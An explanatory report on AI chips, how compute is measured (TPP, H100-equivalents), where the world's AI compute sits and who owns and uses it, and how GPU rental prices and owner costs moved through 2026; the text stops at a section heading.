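# How the price and global distribution of AI computing power are changing

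## What is AI computing power, and how is it measured?

AI computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors specialised for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Building a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Only a few firms in a few countries can make the chips, so governments now care almost as much as buyers do about where they go.

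### What an AI chip does

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce text, a computer turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by parameters arranged in large grids (matrices) and adds up the results, over and over. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the whole computation as a sequence of matrix multiplications with some lighter steps in between. An ordinary processor handles a few calculations at a time and switches freely between tasks. An AI chip gives up most of that flexibility to do many thousands of multiplications at once.

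Training sets the model's parameters. The chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter slightly. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. All the chips work on the same model and must constantly exchange their adjustments, so they usually sit close together with fast links between them.

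Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its parameters. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the chips also have to compute corrections to the parameters. Each request is a small, separate job, so operators can spread inference across many sites, but the work continues for as long as people use the model. The same chips can usually handle both training and inference. Developers tend to move training to new hardware first. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and older chips stay in wide use after that.

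### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a good chip to follow because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and the industry now compares other chips to it.

Nvidia, a California company, designs processors but, like most chip designers, owns no factory for making them. The same is true of its American rivals AMD, Google and Amazon, which sometimes also use another firm as an intermediary. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, for example, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with the manufacturer. AI developers have also begun to design chips. OpenAI has one called Jalapeño, and *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests comparing it with an Nvidia part.

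The manufacturer is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It prints the design onto silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan, though it is also investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The process produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The H100's logic die has 80 billion transistors.

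The die needs data to work on, so it must have memory right beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the scarcest. The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic die in a single device. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

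IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how manufacturers mount packaged chips on boards, put the boards into servers and slot the servers into racks. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this assembly, as do American server firms such as Dell and Supermicro. An H100 server usually holds eight of the chips, and Nvidia's newer rack systems link 72 chips.

The racks are installed in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and network connections. Most of the largest data centres belong to the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) or to neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of chip shipments, estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. So 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts.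 When companies announce data centres, they often give the size in gigawatts. At that rate, one gigawatt would power some 700,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips that each draw more power.

Huawei's chips take a different route. US export controls cut the company off from TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

### The units

"Compute" can mean either the number of operations (single multiplications or additions) that a chip or data centre can do each second, or the total number of operations that a job, such as a training run, takes.

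A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with, which is set by how many bits store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations the chip can do per second. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones, so a speed rating means very little without the bit length.

The US government's measure deals with this by multiplying the two together. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers:

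$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

With 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, about 990 trillion operations per second, and the product comes out the same.

Some of the speeds Nvidia publishes for the H100 assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips parameters that someone has set to zero in a regular pattern. Nvidia lists the 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values without it are half as high, which makes the 8-bit speed 1,979 trillion. TPP and most careful comparisons use these "dense" figures, which exclude sparsity. Nvidia's sheet also lists 1,979 as the 16-bit speed with sparsity, so a reader who multiplies that number by 16 gets twice the correct TPP.

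TPP matters because US export controls use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls, rewrote its main AI chip control in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Applicants for a licence to export such chips must state the total TPP of each item, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulation.

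Analysts counting the world's chips prefer a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Nvidia's GB300, from its later Blackwell generation, has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix*, 2026), so 100,000 GB300s equal about 250,000 H100e.

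Converting Huawei's Ascend 910C to H100e requires a little more guesswork. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the chip's 8-bit rating by doubling its 16-bit rating, because the researchers found no published 8-bit figure. This gives 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, which divided by 1,979 is 0.76 to 0.81 H100e. The paper estimates that Huawei produced around 600,000 of these chips in 2025, equivalent to about 460,000 H100e.

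The table applies the same arithmetic to six chips. The speeds of the GB300, TPUv7 and Trainium2 are approximate because they are calculated from their ratios to the H100.

| Chip | Designer | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP at 8 bits | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 15,800 | 1 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 4,950 | 39,600 | 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 4,550 | 36,400 | 2.3 |
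| Trainium2 | Amazon | 1,300 | 10,400 | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 1,500–1,600 | 12,000–12,800 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 560–800 | 4,500–6,400 | 0.28–0.40 |

Counting chips instead of H100e can thus mislead badly: a million 910Bs have less rated speed than 200,000 GB300s.

Rental prices use another unit, the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip rented for one hour. The chip's speed determines how much computation that hour provides. At full rated speed, an H100 does about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, but training runs fall well short of that. At 40% of the rated speed, which is plausible, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 35 million H100-hours, or ten weeks on 20,000 chips. A GB300 does more operations in an hour than an H100, so a price per GPU-hour is hard to interpret without knowing which chip it covers.

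### What the rated speed leaves out

H100e and TPP are both based on a chip's specified speed. In practice, a chip often runs slower because numbers don't arrive as fast as the chip can multiply them.

When a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, runs on one H100, the parameters fill 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all of them, which takes about 21 milliseconds at its memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The user therefore gets at most 48 tokens per second, and the chip's arithmetic units, whose speed the rating measures, sit idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the output, while doubling the rated speed would barely change it.

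Operators get around this by serving many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each request also needs some memory, and this model leaves only 10 gigabytes free. Operators usually split the model across several chips, so performance also depends on how fast the chips can exchange data. An H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second, roughly a quarter of the speed at which it reads its own memory.

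*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index in November that takes these factors into account. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this index, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. Its rated speed is only 2.5 times as high. The same silicon also does about 1.9 times as much work per chip in linked groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

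A measured result is consistent with those modelled figures. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, in a test with coding agents, a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents at once and an H200 only 1.4. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory but the same rated speed. Nvidia recorded these results itself and had a strong incentive to tune the newer system well, so the rough size of the gap is more reliable than the exact ratio.

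Software can change measured performance about as much as a new generation of chips. Nvidia says that software improvements alone cut the cost per token on its B200 chip to a fifth in two months. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the neocloud Nebius, described by Nexithon Technologies, a server with eight Nvidia chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour when it kept earlier parts of each conversation in shared storage instead of recomputing them. WEKA sells that kind of storage, but the gain has a clear explanation. Without the shared storage, 60% of the work of reading in text was spent on text the system had already processed.

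H100e is still a useful unit. Rated speed is a better guide for training than for running models, because in training each reading of the parameters serves a very large batch of text. But totals in H100e understate the growth in what the world's chips can do for users. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. The figure of 0.76 to 0.81 for Huawei's 910C also compares only rated arithmetic speed, and doesn't account for the chip's memory, its links or the software that developers would have to use with it.

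### Location, ownership, use and permission

Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about a million Trainium2 chips by the start of 2026, or some 670,000 H100e, which the AI developer Anthropic uses. These chips are part of the United States' total when compute is counted by country, Amazon's when it is counted by owner, and Anthropic's when it is counted by user. All three counts are correct, but people who say that someone "has" a certain amount of compute often don't say which they mean.

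The choice matters most for the developers of frontier models. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a ranking by ownership would show these two leading developers with almost none. Use is also the hardest of the three to measure. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for Microsoft's own customers, either company could count as the user, and Epoch AI estimates that such decisions change its figures for the developers involved by around 10% to 25%.

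A firm can own advanced chips lawfully and still not be free to resell them. US export rules still apply to advanced chips abroad, including many made outside the United States. A licence covers a particular sale, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for the purchase order and generally limits the licence to the quantity on it.

Suppose a Malaysian company buys Nvidia servers, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and rents them over the internet to a Chinese developer in Beijing. This is remote access, the use of chips in another country without importing them. Customs records would show the compute in Malaysia under a Malaysian owner, although the Chinese developer is its only user. Whether this is legal depends on the American rules in force at the time. A chip smuggled into Shenzhen is in China and has a Chinese owner and user, but it is there without American permission.

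## Where is the world's AI computing power, and who owns it?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with a combined rated speed of about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. An earlier estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was more than 15 million. The later figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by then and that Google owned about 3.7 million H100e of its TPUs. That leaves around 3 million for Amazon, AMD, Huawei and everyone else.

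Perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running. Epoch AI counts a chip as sold when the vendor recognises the revenue, which can be when the hardware reaches a server assembler, and assembly and installation then take weeks or months. Because the stock is growing so fast, even a short delay means that a large share of it is not yet running. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, which implies that Google was running 3.4 million of its 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025.

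### How fast the stock is growing

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. By July 2026, Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recognised any sales of it.

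*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives an older figure of 3.3-fold growth a year, which doesn't really conflict with this. It fits a single trend to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, so the 2023 surge raises the average. Despite the title, the figure is the growth rate of sales, not of total capacity.

Some of the growth comes from faster chips rather than more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which places Google's TPU orders, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

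After sales growth slows, the stock, meaning everything sold to date, grows faster than sales for a while because the early years contribute so little to the total. The table starts with a hypothetical 1 unit of sales in 2022 and applies You's growth rates.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
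| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 2026 | 93.75 | 2.5× | 153.25 | 2.6× |

The two rates converge if sales keep growing steadily. Li's estimate that the world's rated compute grew 2.6-fold in a year is about what this simple model predicts. Even if sales were flat in 2027, the total stock in the table would grow by 61%.

### Shares by country

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives these as the main results of a project on chip imports that Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026.

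Melito and Juniewicz worked mainly from customs records. This is possible because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report on the project, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). A chip bound for Virginia therefore has to cross at least one border, and usually leaves a record on both sides. In principle, a country's share is what it imports, minus what it sends on to other countries, plus what it makes at home. But customs forms give the type and value of goods, not their computing power, so anyone using them has to estimate how many H100e a given value of servers contains.

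Trade records can also contradict each other. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A researcher who relied on Malaysia's figures would place in Malaysia $3.2 billion of servers that China recorded as imports.

Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, and Europe probably has the largest part of that. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* describes a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that ranked the United States first with roughly 75%, China second with about 10%, and then the European Union, Norway and Japan. If that ranking was right, the EU as a whole had less than 10% at the time, and no country in the Gulf or South-East Asia had as much as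 Japan. But the world's total computing power for AI has more than doubled since then, so a few large data centres could have changed the order.

The American share seems to be rising. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, those six months would account for nearly 40% of all the compute since 2022. For the overall share to come out at 72%, the United States must have received only about 68% of the earlier chips. (何 also mentions an older Epoch AI estimate of about 75% for the end of 2025, which would make the rise much smaller. That estimate predates the customs project, so the comparison within the customs data is probably the better guide.)

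China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. This gap has been attributed to China's reliance on lower-performance chips and to export controls.

### Why estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%

Three estimates put China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, about 10% and about 15%. All three come from work that Epoch AI did or took part in, and they differ mostly because they count different things.

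The figure of just over 5% comes from Epoch AI's data on chip owners. *AI Chip Owners* explains that the Chinese category covers companies based in the People's Republic of China, wherever their chips are. The distinction between ownership and location matters little here, because most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. The figure also excludes smuggled chips, which matters much more. Those chips are presumably still in the world total, because Nvidia reported the sales, but they are counted under other owners.

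Adding the smuggled chips closes most of the gap to 10%. Epoch AI estimates that they totaled 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's total. That implies China had about 2 million H100e with the smuggled chips, or 9% to 10% of the world's compute, and about 1.3 million without them, or a little over 6%. The 90% confidence interval for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so smuggled chips could add anywhere from about 1 to 7 percentage points to China's share.

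The customs-based figure of 10% probably includes many of these chips already. Goods sold in violation of American law can still pass through Chinese customs normally, as the $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia apparently did.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI compiled a list of individual AI supercomputers. They found that about 75% of the total performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. But their list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute as of March 2025, so the national shares depend heavily on which systems they happened to find.

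Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI data on such systems and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. These numbers still give China the highest of the three shares because the list misses most American compute too. If the true shares were 72% for the United States and 10% for China, the list would show 75% and 15% if it included Chinese compute at about 1.4 times the rate of American compute. The list also stops before the large American additions of 2025 and 2026, which may make China's share higher than in the other estimates.

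| China's share | Source | Chips assigned by | Smuggled chips | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Epoch AI, chip owners | Nationality of the owner | Excluded | Most chips sold from 2022 to 2025 |
| About 10% | Epoch AI, chip imports | Country where the chips end up | Probably included in part | Customs and domestic production data since 2022 |
| About 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Location of the system | Included if researchers found the system | 10–20% of world compute, March 2025 |

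The 10% figure is the best of the three for the amount of compute inside China, but it may be somewhat too high. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI compute in the year before April 2026, but only when measured by rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that rated speed may not reflect real performance. However, none of the three figures includes the foreign chips that Chinese companies use by remote access.

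### Which companies own the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The world's total grew several times over in that period, so for their share to rise this much, the five companies must have bought 72% or 73% of the AI compute sold.

Google probably owns more AI computing power than anyone else. It has the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, about a quarter of the world's total. That is more than the 18% located outside the United States and China, though some of Google's chips are part of that 18%. Meta holds roughly 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold a little over a third.

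The data behind these shares covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, which Epoch AI allocates to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It assigns a significant minority of the chips to unidentified "other" customers. Ownership can also be ambiguous, because the technology company that Epoch AI lists as a data centre's owner sometimes shares ownership with developers and outside investors. These problems are unlikely to hide a fall in concentration, but the exact size of the increase is less certain, especially because Epoch AI had to extrapolate some hyperscalers' early purchases from limited evidence.

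All five companies are American, and they often build abroad. Their 71% share of the world's compute is almost as large as the share located in the United States, even without counting SpaceX, CoreWeave and other American owners. American companies therefore control more of the world's compute than is located in the United States.

Hyperscalers use their chips in three main ways. They rent them to customers (except Meta, which has no cloud division), supply their own AI laboratories, and run AI inside existing products. Google and Meta, for instance, use large models to choose which ads and posts people see. Epoch AI isn't sure which of the three uses the most compute.

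### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers and counts all the computing power they use for research, training and inference. The table shows its median estimates for the end of 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI division, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
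|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, plus a small rented share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own or its parent's |

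The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or between 38% and 51% of the compute in operation at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, account for about half of the 6.1 million.

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

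The estimate for Anthropic is based on weaker evidence, a memo to investors in which its competitor OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon and Google designed themselves. Two Amazon campuses alone probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, so a total above a million is plausible.

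Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100e, or 46% of the 3.4 million that Google had running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half. Both guesses could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points or more, so DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. The estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess, that about half of its running chips serve its AI division and the rest are mostly used to recommend posts and advertisements.

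Use also appears to be growing more concentrated. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 and DeepMind's about 3.8-fold, both faster than any estimate for the world as a whole. Anthropic's seems to have grown 5.7-fold, but Epoch AI derived the 2024 figure from spending and the 2025 figure from electrical power, and the company's reported cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold between the two years.

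Some changes in 2026 could reduce the share of AI computing power that hyperscalers own. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs outright, and OpenAI is also reportedly interested in owning compute. SpaceX has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. These deals move compute between companies that already have a lot of it, so they would do little to spread it more widely.

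The five leading developers can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. If their combined computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold, they would be using every AI chip in operation after roughly two years. Well before then, they would have to outbid other users, such as smaller developers and companies running advertising systems, or slow down to the rate at which manufacturers can supply new chips.

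## What does it cost to rent AI chips, and why have prices risen?

In late November 2026, an Nvidia H100 rented for about $3 an hour and a B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for about $11. Rents had fallen through 2024 and most of 2025. Then, between January and October 2026, they reportedly rose by about 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Price series often differ, so estimates of the rise depend a lot on which one is used.

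### Prices since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes H100 prices going back to 2023. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI developers find chips to rent. The ranges below, in dollars per GPU-hour, cover the middle half of the prices it collected.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
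| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

The composite fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, and the midpoint of the one-year range fell by 43%. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) already described H100 price cuts in October 2024, when many new neoclouds were competing for customers. But the one-year price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most of the industry had expected rents to fall further once Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, arrived in large numbers.

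The composite index did not show this rise. It fell slightly, from $2.84 to $2.80, over the same five months, even as on-demand chips sold out. The index gives hyperscalers extra weight, and advertised prices often change only after contract prices do.

Newer chips rose much more. The next table uses prices from Ornn, a trading platform for compute, except in the last row.

| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
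|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | – | 2.03 | 2.31 | – |
| Late April | – | 3.15 | 4.95 | – |
| 7 September | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 | – |
| Peak, October or November | – | 7.77 | 9.95 | 14.30 |
| 23 November | – | 6.53 | 9.07 | 10.87 |
| 28 November | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 | 10.85 |

The venture investor Tunguz reported the spring prices for the B200 and its premium over the H200. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gave the September prices. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, gave the prices for 23 November and each chip's fall from its peak. Together, these figures imply the peaks in the table. The last row comes from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) and may use a slightly different method.

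The B200's rental price thus more than quadrupled between early March and early November. That is hard to reconcile with the reported rise of 120% from January to October, unless the price fell by a third or more early in the year. The two figures may come from different series. Silicon Data, a rival index publisher, recorded much smaller price changes that spring. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to its data, reports that the B200's price rose 24% in March while the H100's barely moved. The H100's price had risen 10% between December and January, while prices for the B200 and the A100, released in 2020, stayed flat.

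### Why the indices disagree

No public exchange sets the price of a GPU-hour, so index publishers have to estimate it from scattered evidence.

Ornn uses only prices paid in completed rentals, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. But if few deals close on a given day, one unusual deal can move the average.

Other publishers collect advertised prices. For example, CF Benchmarks' draft rulebook, *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), describes an index that gathers on-demand H100 prices every hour from 15 approved providers and marketplaces, excluding hyperscalers. The index averages the quotes with equal weight, except that no provider may count for more than 25%. If a provider's average price jumps by more than 33%, the index drops that provider until its price is back within 30% of the median. This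 rule catches typing errors, but it would also exclude a provider that really did raise its prices by 40% before its competitors followed.

Silicon Data started its H100 index in 2025 with 3.5 million data points a day from more than 30 sources, according to *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI*. It tracks neoclouds, where an H100 cost about $2.60 an hour in spring 2026, separately from hyperscalers, where one cost about $7.40. Any index that combines the two depends heavily on how it weights them. Those prices average $3.56 if hyperscalers get 20% of the weight and $5.00 if they get 50%.

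These differences explain most of the gap in mid-October, when an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100 and the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the index gives more weight to large rentals, which tend to be cheaper per hour. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a small provider counted as much as a large one. It also included listings that nobody accepted, which the index leaves out.

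Indices that show similar prices can still differ in how those prices moved. In May, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's climbed slowly to $2.64. Silicon Data's head of research, Steve Hou, attributed this to different data and methods. The guide to Silicon Data's index treats the smoother line as more accurate, but a series can also be smooth because it reacts too slowly, as SemiAnalysis's composite did in early 2026.

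Accuracy will matter more if people start to trade on these numbers. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME announced futures based on Silicon Data's indices, and Intercontinental Exchange announced futures based on Ornn's. Both publishers have investors with an interest in such a market. The trading firms DRW and Jump back Silicon Data, and the venture firm a16z crypto, which published *Investing in Ornn*, backs Ornn.

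### Spot, on-demand and contract prices

Spot capacity is whatever a cloud provider has left over. Its price moves with demand, and the provider can usually take the chips back at short notice. Index publishers also use "spot" more loosely, for the current price of any short rental. On-demand capacity has a posted price, and the customer keeps the chips for as long as they pay. A contract fixes a price for months or years.

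Spot capacity is normally the cheapest of these because it is the least reliable. But in the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis reported customers competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon, several times what the same chip cost on Ornn's index.

On-demand prices move in steps because a provider posts a price and changes it only when nearly all its chips are in use or too many are idle. Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% to 21% on 1 October, its latest increase of the year. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*, reports that Nebius's H100 price rose from $2.95 in May to $4.50, and its B300 price from $6.10 to $9.50. But on-demand customers make up a fairly small part of Nebius's business, so its average revenue per chip rose by less.

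Most rental spending goes through contracts of six months or longer, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts are the most sensitive to shortages because they attract both ordinary companies and large AI developers that have run out of capacity elsewhere. The leading developers hold almost all contracts of four or five years, which cover clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts (about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s) or more.

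A neocloud can borrow from a bank against such a contract. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the chips on to an AI developer, which lets the neocloud borrow on the hyperscaler's credit rating. The hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue in return.

### What a chip costs its owner

A chip that costs $40,000, lasts five years and is rented out 80% of the time provides 35,040 paid hours:

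$$\frac{\$40{,}000}{5 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.8} \approx \$1.14 \text{ per hour}$$

The B300 rented for $10.85 in late November, more than nine times as much. But the chip is only part of the cost. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives a median asking price of $544,280 for a server with eight B300s, or about $68,000 per chip. If the chip accounts for $40,000 of that, the rest of the server costs $28,000 per chip. Latent Space estimated in 2024 that an H100 cost at least $50,000 to install and maintain, before electricity. That suggests networking, storage and installation add perhaps $10,000 per chip.

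The other assumptions in this table are round numbers, chosen to be on the cautious side.

| Cost | Assumption | Dollars per rented hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $40,000 | 1.14 |
| Rest of the server | $28,000 | 0.80 |
| Network, storage, installation | $10,000 | 0.29 |
| Interest | 10% a year on an average debt of $39,000 | 0.56 |
| Space in a data centre | 2.5 kilowatts at $150 per kilowatt a month | 0.64 |
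| Electricity | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.25 |
| Staff, repairs and spares | 5% of hardware cost a year | 0.56 |
| **Total** | | **4.24** |

At $10.85 an hour, the owner would earn back the $78,000 in about 14 months. Even if the chip lasted only three years and were rented half the time, it would cost about $9 per rented hour. Owners can't count on the November 2026 spot price lasting for years, but the example shows that B300 rents were far above the cost of supplying the chips, so scarcity was setting the price.

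The same calculation gives a very different result for the H100. A new H100 server costs about $40,600 per chip. With the same assumptions and 1.4 kilowatts of power, the total cost is about $2.66 an hour, compared with a late-November rent of $2.95. Buying new H100s to rent out is therefore a poor bet, since the rent would have to stay near that level for five more years. But a company that already owns H100s has already paid for them, so it gains from renting them out at any price above the roughly $0.86 an hour it spends on space, power and maintenance.

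### Why old chips gained value

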